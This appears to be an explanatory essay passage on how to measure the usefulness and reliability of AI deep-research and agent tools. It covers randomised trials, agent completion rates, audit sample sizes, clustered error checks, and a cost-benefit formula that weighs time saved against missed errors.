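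A randomised trial can measure how a tool affects people's work. The evaluator randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without the tool, then compares the time taken and the quality of the results. In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR ran such a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, and programming isn't web research, but the result is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of time saved. Such trials are slow and expensive, and people who depend on AI may refuse to take part if they might have to work without it, which would leave a sample of unusually sceptical users.

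Completion rates on delegated tasks come closest to what a user wants to know. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures for agents that its own researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
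|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These were AI research tasks, such as writing code and monitoring experiments, so the 46% isn't an estimate of how often a deep-research system writes a sound report. The same method could work for reports, though.

The main bias is that users choose what to delegate. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they gave to agents between March and October. This could greatly affect the average success rate, because success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs models for users. If staff at first split their requests equally between those two jobs, then learned to delegate monitoring four times out of five, the average would rise from 52% to 68% without any improvement in the agent.

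OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, explains how the company first measured success. An AI classifier judged each outcome, and OpenAI excluded the uncertain ones. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, this method gives 50%, but the true figure could be between 40% and 60%. The uncertain group would be much larger for research reports, because users often don't know whether a report is right. The September report also found that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so a completion rate means little unless it accounts for human help.

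An evaluator could contact users a month after they received a research report and ask whether they had used it, how much of it they had redone and whether anyone had found errors in it.

### How many reports would an audit need?

Suppose that auditors check n randomly chosen reports and find no serious error. If the share of all reports with a serious error is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

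(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If an audit of 60 reports finds no serious errors, the true share of reports with a serious error could still be as high as 5%. Finding one such report among the 60 would raise that upper bound to almost 8%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 reports without a serious error, or 1,200 hours of work if an expert needs four hours to audit each one.

The calculation also assumes that auditors catch every faulty report. If they catch only half of them, the bound doubles, so 60 reports judged clean would be compatible with a true rate of about 10%. An average can also hide poor reliability on one subject. If a tenth of all requests concern local regulations and a tenth of the resulting reports contain a serious error, those reports add only one percentage point to the overall rate.

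Checking individual claims seems to give a larger sample, since 50 reports with 20 claims each provide 1,000 claims. But errors within a report tend to cluster. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, where m is the number of claims checked per report and ρ is the correlation between them:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 20 and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 1,000 claims therefore carry as much information as about 208 independent ones (1,000/4.8). If 5% of the claims are wrong, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Treating the claims as independent would understate it as 1.4.

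Auditors can get more information from the same effort by checking fewer claims in more reports. Checking five claims from each of 200 reports also makes 1,000, but the design effect is only 1.8, so they give as much information as about 556 independent claims. However, someone who checks five claims won't notice what the report left out.

### When does the time saved outweigh the errors?

An error rate alone doesn't tell the official whether to use the system. The average benefit per report, in hours, is

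B = T − C − qL

where T is the time saved, C the time spent checking, q the chance that a serious error gets past the user, and L the cost of such an error. Suppose a report saves four hours of work, takes an hour to check, and has a 5% chance of containing an error that the user misses and that costs 40 hours to put right:

B = 4 − 1 − 0.05 × 40 = 1 hour

The system is worth using, but only by a small margin. If q rose above 7.5%, the user would lose time on average. Skipping the check would save an hour, but would be worthwhile only if it raised q by less than 2.5 percentage points.

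The average also doesn't show how much the results vary. In this example, 19 out of 20 reports save three hours each, and the other loses 37 hours. About 36% of people who commission 20 reports will have no missed errors, and they may sincerely recommend the tool because it saved them three hours every time. Even with an exact record of every gain and loss, an average over 290 reports would have a margin of error of about one hour, which is as large as the average saving.

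Published tests of deep-research systems leave most of this calculation blank. In the table, the 5% chance of a missed error is the product of two quantities that evaluators would have to measure separately:

| Quantity | Example | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 4 hours | makers' estimates and users' impressions |
| Time spent checking | 1 hour | unmeasured |
| Reports with a serious error | 10% | results on evaluators' tasks, not on a random sample of real reports |
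| Share of those errors the user misses | 50% | unmeasured |
| Cost of a missed error | 40 hours | unmeasured |

One experiment could fill two of these gaps. An evaluator could give people reports in their own field that contain known errors, let them check the reports as they normally would, and record how long they took and which errors they found. The participants would have to know that the reports might contain planted errors, so they would probably check more carefully than usual and miss fewer errors than they would in real use.

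The loss from a missed error is harder to generalise because it depends on what the user does with the report. For a council about to order forty buses, 400 hours might be a low estimate, and much of the loss would fall on people who never saw the report. With L = 400 and the other figures unchanged, the system saves time only if q is below 0.75%. Auditors would need 400 clean reports to establish a rate that low without relying on the official to catch any errors.
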